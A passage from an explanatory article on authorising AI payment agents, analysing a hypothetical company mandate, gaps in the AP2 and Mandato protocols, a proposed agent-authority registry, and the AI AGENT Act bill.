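| C: early payments | Eleven go out, and the weekly total stops the other nineteen | $2,516,400 |

The company would have kept its $45,000 and stayed well within its loan terms. It would have given up $7,600 of the $12,000 in discounts.

Payment A gets through because the invoice was approved, the supplier's account was genuine, and the amount was under both caps. The finance chief could add a rule that the agent may pay each invoice only once. This would work if the software could recognise a second copy of an invoice, even in a different format.

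The mandate doesn't settle whether the company wanted the eleven early payments. Suppose the company had to pay $600,000 in wages on Monday. The early payments would have reduced the balance left after wages from $2,352,000 to $1,916,400, putting the company in breach of its loan again. The agent would still have followed every line of the mandate, because the cash rule applied to the balance that weekend and didn't account for the wages due on Monday.

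The treasurer could then say that no sensible person would pay suppliers early just before payday. The vendor could answer that the company had set a minimum balance and the agent had kept to it. This is the original dispute over payment C on a smaller scale, and the signature strengthens the vendor's position.

The company could end that dispute by requiring the treasurer to approve every early payment, which would leave the agent nothing to decide about discounts. That may be the right choice for a company that has never worked out how much cash it needs each week.

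Existing systems could carry only part of this mandate:

| Rule | AP2 | Mandato |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 per payment | Standard limit | Standard limit |
| $500,000 a week | Standard budget, with a new mandate each week | Standard quota, with a new mandate each week |
| $2,000,000 minimum cash | Needs a custom rule | Needs an extension, because the rules cover the request and its context, not the bank balance |
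| Confirmed bank details | Needs a custom rule | A list of approved account numbers, with a person confirming any others |
| Discounts that save money | Can't check it as written | Can't check it as written |

The most surprising gap is that AP2's list of allowed payees omits bank account numbers. It identifies a business by an identifier, its name and perhaps its website. Payment B named the real supplier, so it could have matched the list.

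Companies can write custom rules for AP2, but a firm checking a payment must treat any rule it doesn't recognise as failed. A company that added a minimum cash balance would have its payments refused until the firm checking them supported that rule. The firm would also need to see the company's bank balance, so the company's own bank is the obvious choice, if the bank agrees.

### Could suppliers check the agent's authority too?

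The thirty suppliers in the example could keep their money partly because they could not have known about the company's limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, that could change this for dealings between companies. According to the paper, current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it that authority.

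Under one proposal, an independent register would link each AI agent to an identified person or company. A machine-readable contract would be cryptographically attached to the agent, and software would check the contract each time the agent acted. The contract could also incorporate the laws then in force.

For an invoice, this might mean that the supplier's software looks up the paying agent, confirms which company it acts for, and checks whether the contract allows early payment. If the contract required the treasurer's approval for early payments totaling more than $100,000, software with access to all thirty payments would stop the batch. A supplier that accepted the money anyway would struggle to argue that the agent had apparent authority.

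Suppliers may not want to see a customer's limits. At present they can accept a payment without investigating the customer's finances, and knowing the limits could give them a reason to worry about every discount. Companies may also not want thirty suppliers to know how much cash a lender makes them hold. It might be better to tell the supplier only whether the payment was within the limits.

The proposal would also need many companies to join the same system. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists participants outside the framework and drafting the contracts among its limitations, and testing in practice among its open questions. For now, a company that wants its suppliers to respect a limit could write it into its ordinary supply contracts.

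### What the AI AGENT Act would require

US senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. According to Luitel's article in Fortune, it covers "custodial user agents", which act for a user in a way that is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. The bill would generally require these agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users.

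The bill would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop technical standards for verifying that a user had given an agent authority and for keeping records that an auditor can check.

Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring evidence linking the different companies' systems, from the user's request to the final result. The user with the unwanted shirt might therefore be no better off. Luitel wants each purchase to carry a signed record that identifies the user's account, the agent and the task, so that the retailer and the payment service can check it.

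The criticism is fair, because the companies involved in a purchase have little reason to make their records fit together unless a law or a card network requires it. But meeting such a requirement would be expensive for small shops, which may need their payment firms to do the checking for them, as AP2 allows.

Linked records would help the company in the example trace payment B from the fraudster's email, through the agent, to the bank account that received the money. For payment C, the company could use them to trace thirty correct payments back to one sentence about discounts, but it would still have to show what it meant by that sentence.
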